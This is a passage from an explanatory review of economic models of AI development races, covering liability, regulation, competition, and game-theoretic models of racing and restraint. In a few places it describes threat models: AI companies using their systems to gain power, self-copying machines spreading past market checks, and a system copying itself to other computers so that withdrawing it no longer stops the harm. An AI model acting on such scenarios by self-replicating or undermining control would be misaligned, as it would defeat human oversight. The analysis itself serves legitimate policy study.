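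Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, examined two possible remedies. Governments could allow only companies with enough money, or enough insurance, to take part in a risky activity. Both rules could shut out useful small firms, and insurance makes a company less careful if the insurer can't observe the company's precautions.

Friedman would instead make the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible one can't, which would give them a reason to watch each other. In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government charge developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk each one creates. An advance fee doesn't depend on anybody surviving to collect damages, but it can only be as good as the estimates.

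*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls for strict liability when a powerful model causes a catastrophe. This would close the gap that negligence rules leave, but Shavell's result counts against the proposal, because a shortage of assets weakens a company's care more under strict liability than under negligence. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability for companies could also raise the cost of insurance and so hurt the people it is meant to protect.

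### Rules that lag behind the technology

When Askell and colleagues wrote, governments had few rules aimed at AI. By 2025, Trout could cite legislators in New York and California who were drafting laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and both states now have such laws. But a law can go out of date quickly. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size. If developers make a smaller model just as dangerous, the rule won't cover it. Regulators also tend to know less about the technology than the companies do.

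Courts can apply existing law to a new technology without waiting for a new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. But a final judgment can take years or even decades, and most cases settle before there is one. Victims also have to prove what caused their loss, and someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of AI may never find out that AI was involved.

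Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil sees the central problem as developers imposing risks on other people, which liability addresses directly. This case is convincing for harms that a developer could pay for, since the threat of damages gives the developer a reason to use what it knows about its own system to prevent them. For larger harms, governments need rules or charges that take effect before an accident.

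Most industries have managed with rules that came late, but the danger of delay depends on what can happen in the meantime. If the harm is limited, a late rule still prevents the next accident.

### Whether faster is still better

The case for fast invention depends on society gaining more from speed than the inventing firm does. AI might meet this condition more easily than most inventions. If it turns out to be useful in almost every industry, as Askell and colleagues think possible, its developers will capture only part of the benefit. Each year of delay would then deprive patients, workers and customers of some of that benefit.

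But if the possible accident is large enough, even a small extra risk of it can cancel the gain from racing. The two racing firms in the previous section were expected to take 4.8 years to produce the invention, compared with 7.5 if they coordinated their research. Suppose the invention is worth 500 million dollars to society. After research costs, the race leaves society about 27 million dollars better off than coordination. Then suppose that hurrying creates a chance of a 10 billion dollar accident on the day the invention arrives. If that chance is above about a third of 1 percent, racing is worse than coordination.

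Racing doesn't have to make a product less safe. Askell and colleagues assume that money spent on safety speeds up development less than the same money spent elsewhere. That is probably true of a long series of tests before release, but it is less true of research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, since that also makes the model easier to sell.

Safety research also has spillovers. Friedman points out that once a company releases a tool for controlling AI behavior, others can easily copy it, so the company that paid for it has trouble making a profit. Companies may do too little safety research for the same reason they do too little research in general.

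More competition can make this worse. Much of the cost of safety research comes before a company sells anything and doesn't depend on how many customers it has. Trout notes that when more rivals divide the market, each sells less and so gains less from investing in this research. Competition could bring capable AI sooner while reducing the work that would make it safe. Trout found little good evidence on whether this happens in practice, and studies of pollution control have given conflicting results.

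### Rivals as a check on power

Ordinary competition also keeps the winner from staying on top forever. This may matter even more for AI, because the winner could gain power as well as profits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that general AI would be an input to almost every other business, and that a few companies could supply it to the whole world. Such a company could cripple a firm, or even a country, by refusing to serve it. Carvalho therefore considers competition policy (laws that limit monopolies) critical for spreading the benefits of AI.

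Competition is a defense against this kind of power because customers can turn to another supplier if one makes unacceptable demands. A government with the most advanced AI also has less power over other countries if several of them have something nearly as good. This argument doesn't depend on lower prices, and it deserves weight even from people who worry mainly about accidents. Grey and Segerie count a permanent tyranny as an existential disaster, so a monopoly on general AI could itself be a mistake that people can't correct.

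But a race can produce the monopoly that competition is supposed to prevent. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that when firms race continually to stay ahead, one tends to become entrenched as the leader. In AI this could happen quickly if a single advance put one company years ahead, and that company could then use its systems to undermine its rivals.

In Carvalho's own scenario, governments are desperate not to fall behind rival countries, so they exempt their AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to take over large parts of other industries, such as energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. Competition between the United States and China thus reduces competition within each country. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case that depends on how difficult and expensive it is to catch up with the best models.

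Rivalry is therefore a good check on power if followers can stay close, but a poor one if a small lead tends to grow. A close race also puts the most pressure on safety. A developer far ahead has room to slow down and be careful, as Askell and colleagues note, but it also has the most power to abuse. People who fear an accident more than tyranny will tend to prefer one cautious leader, while those who fear tyranny more will tend to prefer several close competitors.

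Competition policy doesn't have to encourage racing, though. A regulator can block a merger, or stop a large firm from shutting out newcomers, without increasing the reward for arriving a month earlier. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down could help competition by keeping the leader within reach, or hurt it by protecting all of them from new rivals.

### When the product can copy itself

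All five conditions assume a product is something people make and sell. An AI system that helps build other AI systems might not fit that description. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether competitive markets could keep such a system under control.

In the model, each firm runs one machine, which turns electricity into output. The machine's software determines how much of the output becomes new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. In an efficient economy, every machine makes one replacement for itself and people get everything else. People control the electricity, so they can unplug a machine at any time.

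Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself instead of one. If buyers can see the error, the market price of such machines can fall to zero. Firms then lose money on the electricity the machines need to multiply, so the machines don't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity as the others, and each generation of them is 10 percent larger than the last. Starting from one machine in a million, they would be as numerous as the originals after about 145 generations.

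In reality buyers would probably know something about a machine but not everything, so Ely and Szentes also let them see an imperfect signal of how many copies each machine makes. Even a very accurate signal works much less well than perfect knowledge. A smaller error in a machine gives it less of an advantage, but the chance of detection shrinks faster than the advantage does, so some errors are small enough to spread however accurate the signal is. In the only stable outcome, machines produce nothing but more machines and people have nothing to consume.

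The 2023 post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, on the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, shares the paper's title and suggests several ways to change this result. Machines might become more expensive to make as their numbers grow, people might find contracts that give the machines better incentives, or faulty machines might harm each other instead of us as they multiply. *The Selfish Machine*, which responds to a related argument about natural selection and AI, objects that markets needn't favor selfish systems, because people do the selecting. People also select the machines in Ely and Szentes's model, through the prices they pay, but they can't see exactly what they are choosing. The objection is therefore strongest where developers can test a system thoroughly before they copy it.

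Ely and Szentes proved that prices alone can't control a product that copies itself and that buyers can't fully inspect. They didn't estimate how likely such an economy is, and their model has no regulator who could inspect machines or ban them. Every firm in the model is also too small to affect prices, so the proof doesn't show whether a monopolist would do better. A monopolist might have just as much trouble inspecting the machines.

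## Models of a race in which one developer's failure harms everyone

In the classic patent-race models, a failed project costs its backers money and hurts nobody else. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) replaced that private loss with a disaster that strikes every team. Later modelers have changed many details, but most have kept the paper's main assumption that a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

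### Safety as a handicap

In one model, several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams never finish, so their precautions don't matter.

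A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company might have high enmity without hating its rival, for example if coming second would bankrupt it.

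Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being the most reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues found the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the *n* teams know.

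| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (*e* × *n*) |
| Only its own capability, *c* | *c* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
| Every team's capability | The leader chooses its lead over the second team, divided by *e* |

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 2. If they know nothing, each expects to win half the time. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10 percent chance of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which takes away the same 5 points. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and there is no risk.

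If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win. A weak team can win only if its rival is even weaker, so it takes more risk in the hope that its rival is. The chance of disaster, averaged over every possible pair of teams, is 33 percent.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.1, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of building a working AI, and it would rather take that chance than lose. The leader therefore chooses 0.1 and has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42 percent.

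The next table gives the chance of disaster for these two teams and for two variations, with µ still at 2.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But whatever the values of µ and *e*, the risk never rises when enmity falls or when skill becomes more important. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They also suggest steering research toward methods where skipping precautions saves little time.

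### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Letting teams see each other's capabilities makes uneven races safer and close races much more dangerous. Suppose the stronger of the two teams has a capability of 1.8. If it can't see its rival's capability, it always chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk is 10 percent. If it can, the risk depends on the gap between them. The risk is 90 percent against a team at 1.7, but zero against a team at 0.5, because the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety.

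The second effect tends to outweigh the first when skill matters a lot. With private information, the winner takes big risks only if its own capability is low, which means every other team's must be low too. That becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. With public information, the danger requires only that the top two teams have similar capabilities, which is much more likely.

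Even in this model, secrecy isn't always safer. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 78 percent when information is private and 67 percent when it is public. Almost every team is weak in that case, so nearly all of them gamble when they can't see each other.

The result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a country with a lead is more likely to win but isn't certain to. They call the strength of this advantage decisiveness. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. In their main numerical example, public information is riskier than private information when a lead of 0.1 gives a country better than about a 65 percent chance of winning, and safer in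 less decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the country rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. If the Americans had known the true numbers, they would have had less reason to hurry. The case is one of four illustrations in the paper, so it doesn't test the theory.

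A small lead in the AI race probably matters little while nobody knows which methods will work, but it could largely decide the outcome near the finish, when detailed knowledge of a rival's progress would be most dangerous. However, these models have no second round in which a team could punish a rival for breaking an agreement, so they leave out one of the main benefits of openness. Gan points out that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

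### Why a disaster that would ruin the racer may not deter it

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a very large disaster might not scare developers into stopping, because a developer suffers the same disaster whether it or a rival causes it.

In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy general AI. The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the AI is safe and the leader gets its value, *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

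Leader: *q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *q*) × *D*

The loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *q* × *V* is more than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 billion dollars and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable the AI must be for deployment to make sense by three standards.

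| Standard | Disaster costs each player $1 trillion | Disaster costs each player $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| The leader expects a gain | $262.5 billion | $512.5 billion |
| The two players together expect a gain | $512.5 billion | $1,012.5 billion |

If the AI is worth 100 billion dollars and a disaster would cost each player 1 trillion, the leader expects to lose 130 billion and the follower 200 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the disaster widens this range because it raises the figure in the second row but not the first.

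Tan's algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on comparing deploying first with following a rival that deploys. Tan justifies this comparison on the grounds that the race has already begun and the opponent will accelerate by default. But if both players wait, neither loses anything, so a player who expects its own restraint to keep the rival waiting compares a loss of 130 billion dollars with a loss of zero. The size of the disaster then determines its choice. Tan has therefore shown only that a bigger disaster doesn't deter a player who thinks the disaster is just as likely if it waits.

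The payoff for second place matters too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. Suppose the advantage is 0.1 and a disaster is worth nothing. A country would then rather be sure of losing safely, which is worth 0.9, than be sure of winning with a 15 percent chance of disaster, which is worth 0.85. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

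In Tan's model, a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to deploy first. Suppose it believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster would cost it 1 trillion dollars, going first lowers its expected loss by 100 billion dollars, so it would deploy first even if the AI earned nothing. In this case, the incentive to hurry grows with the size of the potential disaster.

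If a developer is right that its rival is less careful and would have gone ahead anyway, racing makes the world safer. This is probably the best argument a safety-minded company has for taking part. But two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong. The same reasoning should persuade a less careful developer to let the other go first, though few companies are likely to consider themselves less careful.

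Tan also predicts that a "warning shot" (a limited disaster that people survive) wouldn't stop the race by itself. Players might conclude that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of the disaster cancels out in the model. This prediction has the same weakness as the main result. A warning shot could also convince each side that the other is now frightened enough to wait.

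*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching general AI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. Reaching general AI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which the expected value is negative but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview with the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out while others race would suffer from a catastrophe too, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

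This could explain why the head of an AI company might warn the public about AI while spending billions to build it, and sincerely want a rule that applies to every developer. It doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, since one who wanted to shut out competitors could say the same things.

### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster if capabilities are public or if nobody knows them. In the earlier example with public information, the risk is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. Adding teams can lower the risk when information is private and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

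Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a more surprising exception, in which recklessness is often greatest with two rivals. Each of *N* players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger therefore depends entirely on the player with the loosest limits.

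If there is no catastrophe, one player wins a prize. The parameter α measures how much a stronger technology helps a player win it. In a two-player race, a player whose limits are 10 percent looser than its rival's wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3 and 95 percent of the time when α is 30.

Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains π by winning. A player would accept at most one chance of catastrophe for every ten chances of winning if π is 0.1, and up to ten chances of catastrophe for every chance of winning if π is 10.

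All the players end up with equally loose limits. A player that is more careful than the loosest one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it relaxes its limits to match. Players then stop loosening at the point where a further 1 percent would reduce the chance of survival by α times this percentage:

(*N* − 1) × π / (*N* × (*N* + π))

The table gives the value of this term for two values of π. It also gives the chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and the danger rises in proportion to looseness.

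| Players | Term, π = 0.1 | Chance of catastrophe | Term, π = 10 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 6.7% | 0.417 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 6.1% | 0.513 | 60.6% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 5.2% | 0.536 | 61.6% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 4.5% | 0.533 | 61.5% |

As players join, a small increase in one player's strength becomes less likely to decide the contest, which makes everybody more cautious. But each player also has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so it has less to lose if a catastrophe prevents anybody from winning. When π is 0.1, the prize is so small compared with survival that this second effect hardly matters, and the risk falls with every new player. When π is 10, the second effect is stronger at first, so the risk rises until there are four players and then falls.

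Polborn proved that two is the worst number of competitors whenever π is 1 or less. He considers that condition mild because a player with a π of 1 would accept an even chance of winning or causing a catastrophe. Almost nobody would do so if the catastrophe meant death. The condition is more restrictive for a company that counts only its own money. Suppose a start-up is worth 50 billion dollars and the prize is worth 500 billion. If its owners treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing the company, their π is 10. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and a third or fourth rival makes a race among such companies more dangerous.

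The table shows the safest equilibrium in each case. There is always a worse equilibrium, in which every player drops all its limits because the others have. If α is high enough, it is the only one, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. So in Polborn's model, how much a small advantage helps can matter more than the number of competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and when more firms divide it, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. General AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

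### What each model holds fixed

The two results are compatible because Polborn's players don't have a budget. Restricting a technology only reduces their strength, so a newcomer doesn't take engineers or computing power from anybody, whereas in the 2026 model it does. The 2026 model fits an industry with a limited supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers well, at least in the short run, but it fits less well when a newcomer brings its own money and has its own chips made.

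Splitting a fixed pool of researchers among more firms can also do harm in a simpler way, if the firms keep their safety work to themselves. Suppose an industry has 100 researchers, split evenly among its firms, and every firm assigns half of its researchers to safety. With two firms, the winner has 25 safety researchers working on its product. With five firms it has 10, even though no firm has become more reckless. Sharing safety research would mostly solve this problem.

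The models also differ on who can cause a disaster. Only the winner can in Armstrong and colleagues' main model, while any player can in Polborn's. But Polborn's critical point is the same for everybody, so five equally loose technologies are no more dangerous than one. If each technology could instead fail independently, every additional developer would be another source of danger. For example, if the risks in the π = 0.1 column were independent, two players with a 6.7 percent risk each would have a combined risk of 12.9 percent, and five players with a 4.5 percent risk each would have a combined risk of 20.5 percent. The players might behave differently if they knew this, but the example shows that Polborn's result depends on the danger being shared. Some dangers of AI probably are shared, since developers use similar methods, but a careless release or a stolen model is one company's own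 failure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues studied the same issue with a model in which the loser's precautions also affect the outcome. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who provides it, so each country leaves more of it to the other.

The prize might also shrink as more players enter, since competitors in ordinary markets drive down each other's profits. If π is 10 with two players but competition reduces it to 4 with five players, the chance of catastrophe in Polborn's example falls from 55.6 to 51.6 percent. Price competition that benefits customers would then also make the race a little safer.

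Finally, new competitors may not resemble the old ones. The risk in Polborn's model depends only on the most reckless player. When a player with a π of 10 joins two with a π of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 60.6 percent, as the careful players loosen their limits to keep up. Going from two identical players to five changes the risk much less. More entrants also make it more likely that one of them is unusually reckless. Polborn's comparison leaves this out because it holds the most reckless player's preferences constant.

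The number of competitors has no fixed effect on risk. A new competitor is most dangerous when it draws on the same scarce resources as the existing firms, adds a separate source of danger, or cares less about a disaster than they do. It may reduce risk when it makes winning less valuable or a small advantage less likely to decide the contest.

### Does speed have to cost safety?

Each of these models has a trade-off between safety and success, and the danger would be smaller if the trade-off were weaker. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In Tan's model, the AI becomes safer only as the players spend time on research before deploying it.

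Some safety work also helps sell the product, so Trout expects fierce competition to make developers spend heavily to prevent many kinds of accident. In the Armstrong model's terms, such precautions would raise a team's score, so even a team with no interest in safety would take them.

But some precautions don't help a company's sales. Trout argues that AI companies neglect research into unlikely catastrophes, since customers can't see this research and won't pay for it, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The models are therefore most useful for the precautions that don't help sales. Those precautions may be a small part of safety work, but they include most of what would matter in a catastrophe that customers had no warning of.

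Waiting might also fail to bring safety because some dangers may only show up once people use a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. If a system turns out to be unsafe, its maker can withdraw it, which limits the damage to the first period.

Suppose the two firms would together earn 1 billion dollars of profit per period from a safe product. Both use the same technology, which has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, they would have to pay 4.5 billion dollars in damages. Private testing would reveal any danger. A firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market after its rival arrives. The table gives each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

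| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 400, 400 | 240, 460 |
| **A releases now** | 460, 240 | 350, 350 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms release an untested product. If the first firm to release could keep only 60 percent of the market, each would test if it expected the other to test, and rush if it expected the other to rush. At 55 percent, each would test regardless of what it expected the other to do. The danger is the same in all three cases, and only the reward for being first changes.

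When private testing is poor, competition can have the opposite effect and slow a race down. Each firm may wait for the other to release its product, so that it can find out whether the product is safe and avoid repeating any mistake. Fewer firms may then release early than would maximize the two firms' combined profit, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

This argument for early release assumes that the developer can stop any harm by withdrawing the product. It fails if the harm continues after withdrawal, as it could when a system has copied itself to other computers or helped somebody make a biological weapon.

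Being behind can also make a developer more or less careful, depending on how much it fears losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between countries, a moderately hostile country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. More broadly, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a bigger gap between the countries lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

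### What the models imply for policy

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their example with public information, going from five teams to two would cut the risk by more than a third. But the effect depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.1. The leader is ahead by 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the two trailing teams combined and reached 1.7, the lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent.

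Polborn's model gives less support to mergers. When π is 0.1, reducing five players to two raises the chance of catastrophe from 4.5 to 6.7 percent. Only a merger of all the players would remove the danger, because a lone developer in the model has no contest to win and so no reason to loosen its limits. A real monopolist would still have a reason, because a more powerful product is worth more to customers.

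Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes help. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but that its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can leave more for safety, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The same support could make a crowded race more dangerous. None of these models includes the higher prices or the political power that could come with having only one or two suppliers of general AI, so we can't tell from them whether a merger is good overall.

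Tan calculates that the leader's liability should be 2*D*, twice each player's loss from a disaster, so that the leader acts as if it bore both players' losses. If each would lose 1 trillion dollars, the penalty would be 2 trillion, and Tan accepts that no company or country could put up collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller penalty still helps. In the earlier example, a penalty of 100 billion dollars would raise the value at which leading becomes better than following from 12.5 billion to 37.5 billion.

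Tan proposes that developers deposit the money and lose it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if the AI causes no harm. But the formula for 2*D* is for money that is lost only if the AI proves unsafe, so it doesn't give the right size for this deposit.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the penalty should be smaller than the harm. If customers gain 3 dollars for every dollar of the firm's profit, the firm ignores three-quarters of the benefit of releasing its product, so it should pay for only a quarter of the harm. A larger penalty would make it too cautious. Tan's model has no customers, which is one reason the two answers are so far apart. Even the right penalty doesn't end the race in Choi and colleagues' model, because each firm still wants to be first. They suggest that governments reduce first-mover advantages or, where they can't, regulate firms directly.

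Sharing the prize would reduce the reward for being first. One proposal is a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In Tan's example with a $1 trillion loss, the leader would wait as long as is best for the two players combined only if the follower received about 49 percent of the prize. A developer that agreed to this would give up nearly all the advantage of winning, and its rivals would have to trust it to pay.

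Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. They told UChicago Harris that a government project that put safety first could offer a safer route to general AI and lead private firms to be more careful. They find a similar effect when a private firm makes a believable promise to go slower, because its competitors then have less reason to rush.

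The other models suggest that such a project would have to be good at building AI as well as careful. In Tan's example, a company believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and that the government's has a 90 percent chance. The company would let the government go first unless the prize was worth more than 137.5 billion dollars. Against a rival as risky as itself, that threshold would be only 12.5 billion. But the company would hold back only if it expected the government to finish. In Polborn's model, a public developer with strict limits and a weak product would hardly reduce the danger, because the most reckless private company would still determine how great the danger was.

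## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a game that permits restraint

People who think nobody can slow down the AI race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does better by defecting, so reassurance achieves nothing. But a small change in the payoffs produces a game in which two selfish players can hold back without being forced to.

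### Stag hunts and deadlocks

In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each hunter expects the other to do.

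In a deadlock, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so neither wants an agreement to cooperate. A race that both players prefer may still harm outsiders.

In the table, T is again the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone.

| Game | Typical order of payoffs | What two selfish players do |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect, and both prefer it that way |
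| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect, though both would prefer mutual cooperation |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on what they expect |

### Two countries that will build general AI anyway

In Abraham and colleagues' model, one of two countries is certain to develop general AI first. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace, which takes resources away from reducing risk. The first country to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

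Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The table gives the expected payoffs, with country 1's first.

| | Country 2 keeps the baseline pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps the baseline pace** | 60, 60 | 44 − *c*, 76 − *c* |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 76 − *c*, 44 − *c* | 60 − *c*, 60 − *c* |

If country 2 keeps the baseline pace, country 1 can raise its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent by accelerating. First place is worth 80 more than second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16. Accelerating pays if *c* is less than that. The general condition is:

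(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*

If country 2 accelerates, both countries lose *c* whatever country 1 does. The loss cancels out, as the loss from a disaster does in Tan's model, so country 1 does better by 16 if it accelerates too, however large *c* is. If country 2 is careful, country 1's best response depends on *c*. It gets 60 by being careful too, while accelerating alone gets it 66 if *c* is 10 but only 46 if *c* is 30. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 16 and a stag hunt when it is above 16.

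In the stag hunt, a country also has to judge whether its rival will be careful. With these numbers, the baseline pace is better if the chance that the rival will be careful is above 16/*c*. A country needs to be 80 percent sure when *c* is 20, but only 10 percent sure when *c* is 160. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, provided both countries recognize it. The game would be a deadlock only if *c* were negative, meaning that hasty development benefited both countries, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible.

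In the model, both countries suffer the full harm of hasty development even when the careful one wins. If haste instead did harm only when the country that hurried won, the game would become a stag hunt once the harm exceeded about 23 rather than 16, because a country that accelerates alone sometimes loses and does no damage. Above about 53, the baseline pace would be better even against a rival that accelerates, because a careful country that wins prevents the harm. Abraham and colleagues also note that a second country accelerating might add to the danger. If it added more than 16 to the shared harm, a country would again do better to stay careful while its rival hurried.

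Real governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues extend the game to many rounds, with some chance that general AI arrives in each. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, *c* is 10, each country will accelerate forever once it sees the other do so, and neither earns anything from lesser systems along the way. If a country breaks the agreement, there is a 10 percent chance that general AI arrives while it has the advantage, in which case its expected payoff is 66. Otherwise both countries accelerate from then on, and its expected payoff is 50. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 51.6 on average and keeping it is worth 60, so two selfish countries can hold back even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

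The threat fails if the rival is slow to notice. Ten rounds of secret acceleration would give a 65 percent chance of reaching general AI, which raises the value of cheating to 60.4. The threat also fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by accelerating in that round, so neither can credibly promise to cooperate in it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

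### Deciding whether to build at all

In Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperating means building general AI more carefully. Some people who want to end the race want a stricter agreement, under which nobody builds superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. That agreement creates a different game, which switches between a prisoner's dilemma and a game that permits restraint at a different point.

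Suppose each of two rivals decides whether to build. If neither does, both get zero. If one does, its AI causes a disaster with probability *p*, which costs each rival D, and otherwise the builder gets the winner's payoff, W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters. Against a rival that isn't building, a player gains from building if (1 − *p*) × W is more than *p* × D. This is true when:

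*p* < W / (W + D)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile at a 10 percent chance of disaster. The threshold is 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if it is as bad as winning is good.

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 points, coming second to a safe AI is worth 400, and a disaster means a loss of 9,000. As the danger rises, the race becomes each of the three games in turn. The table gives one player's expected payoffs.

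| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 500 | 215 | −70 | Deadlock |
| 8% | 0 | 200 | −76 | −352 | Prisoner's dilemma |
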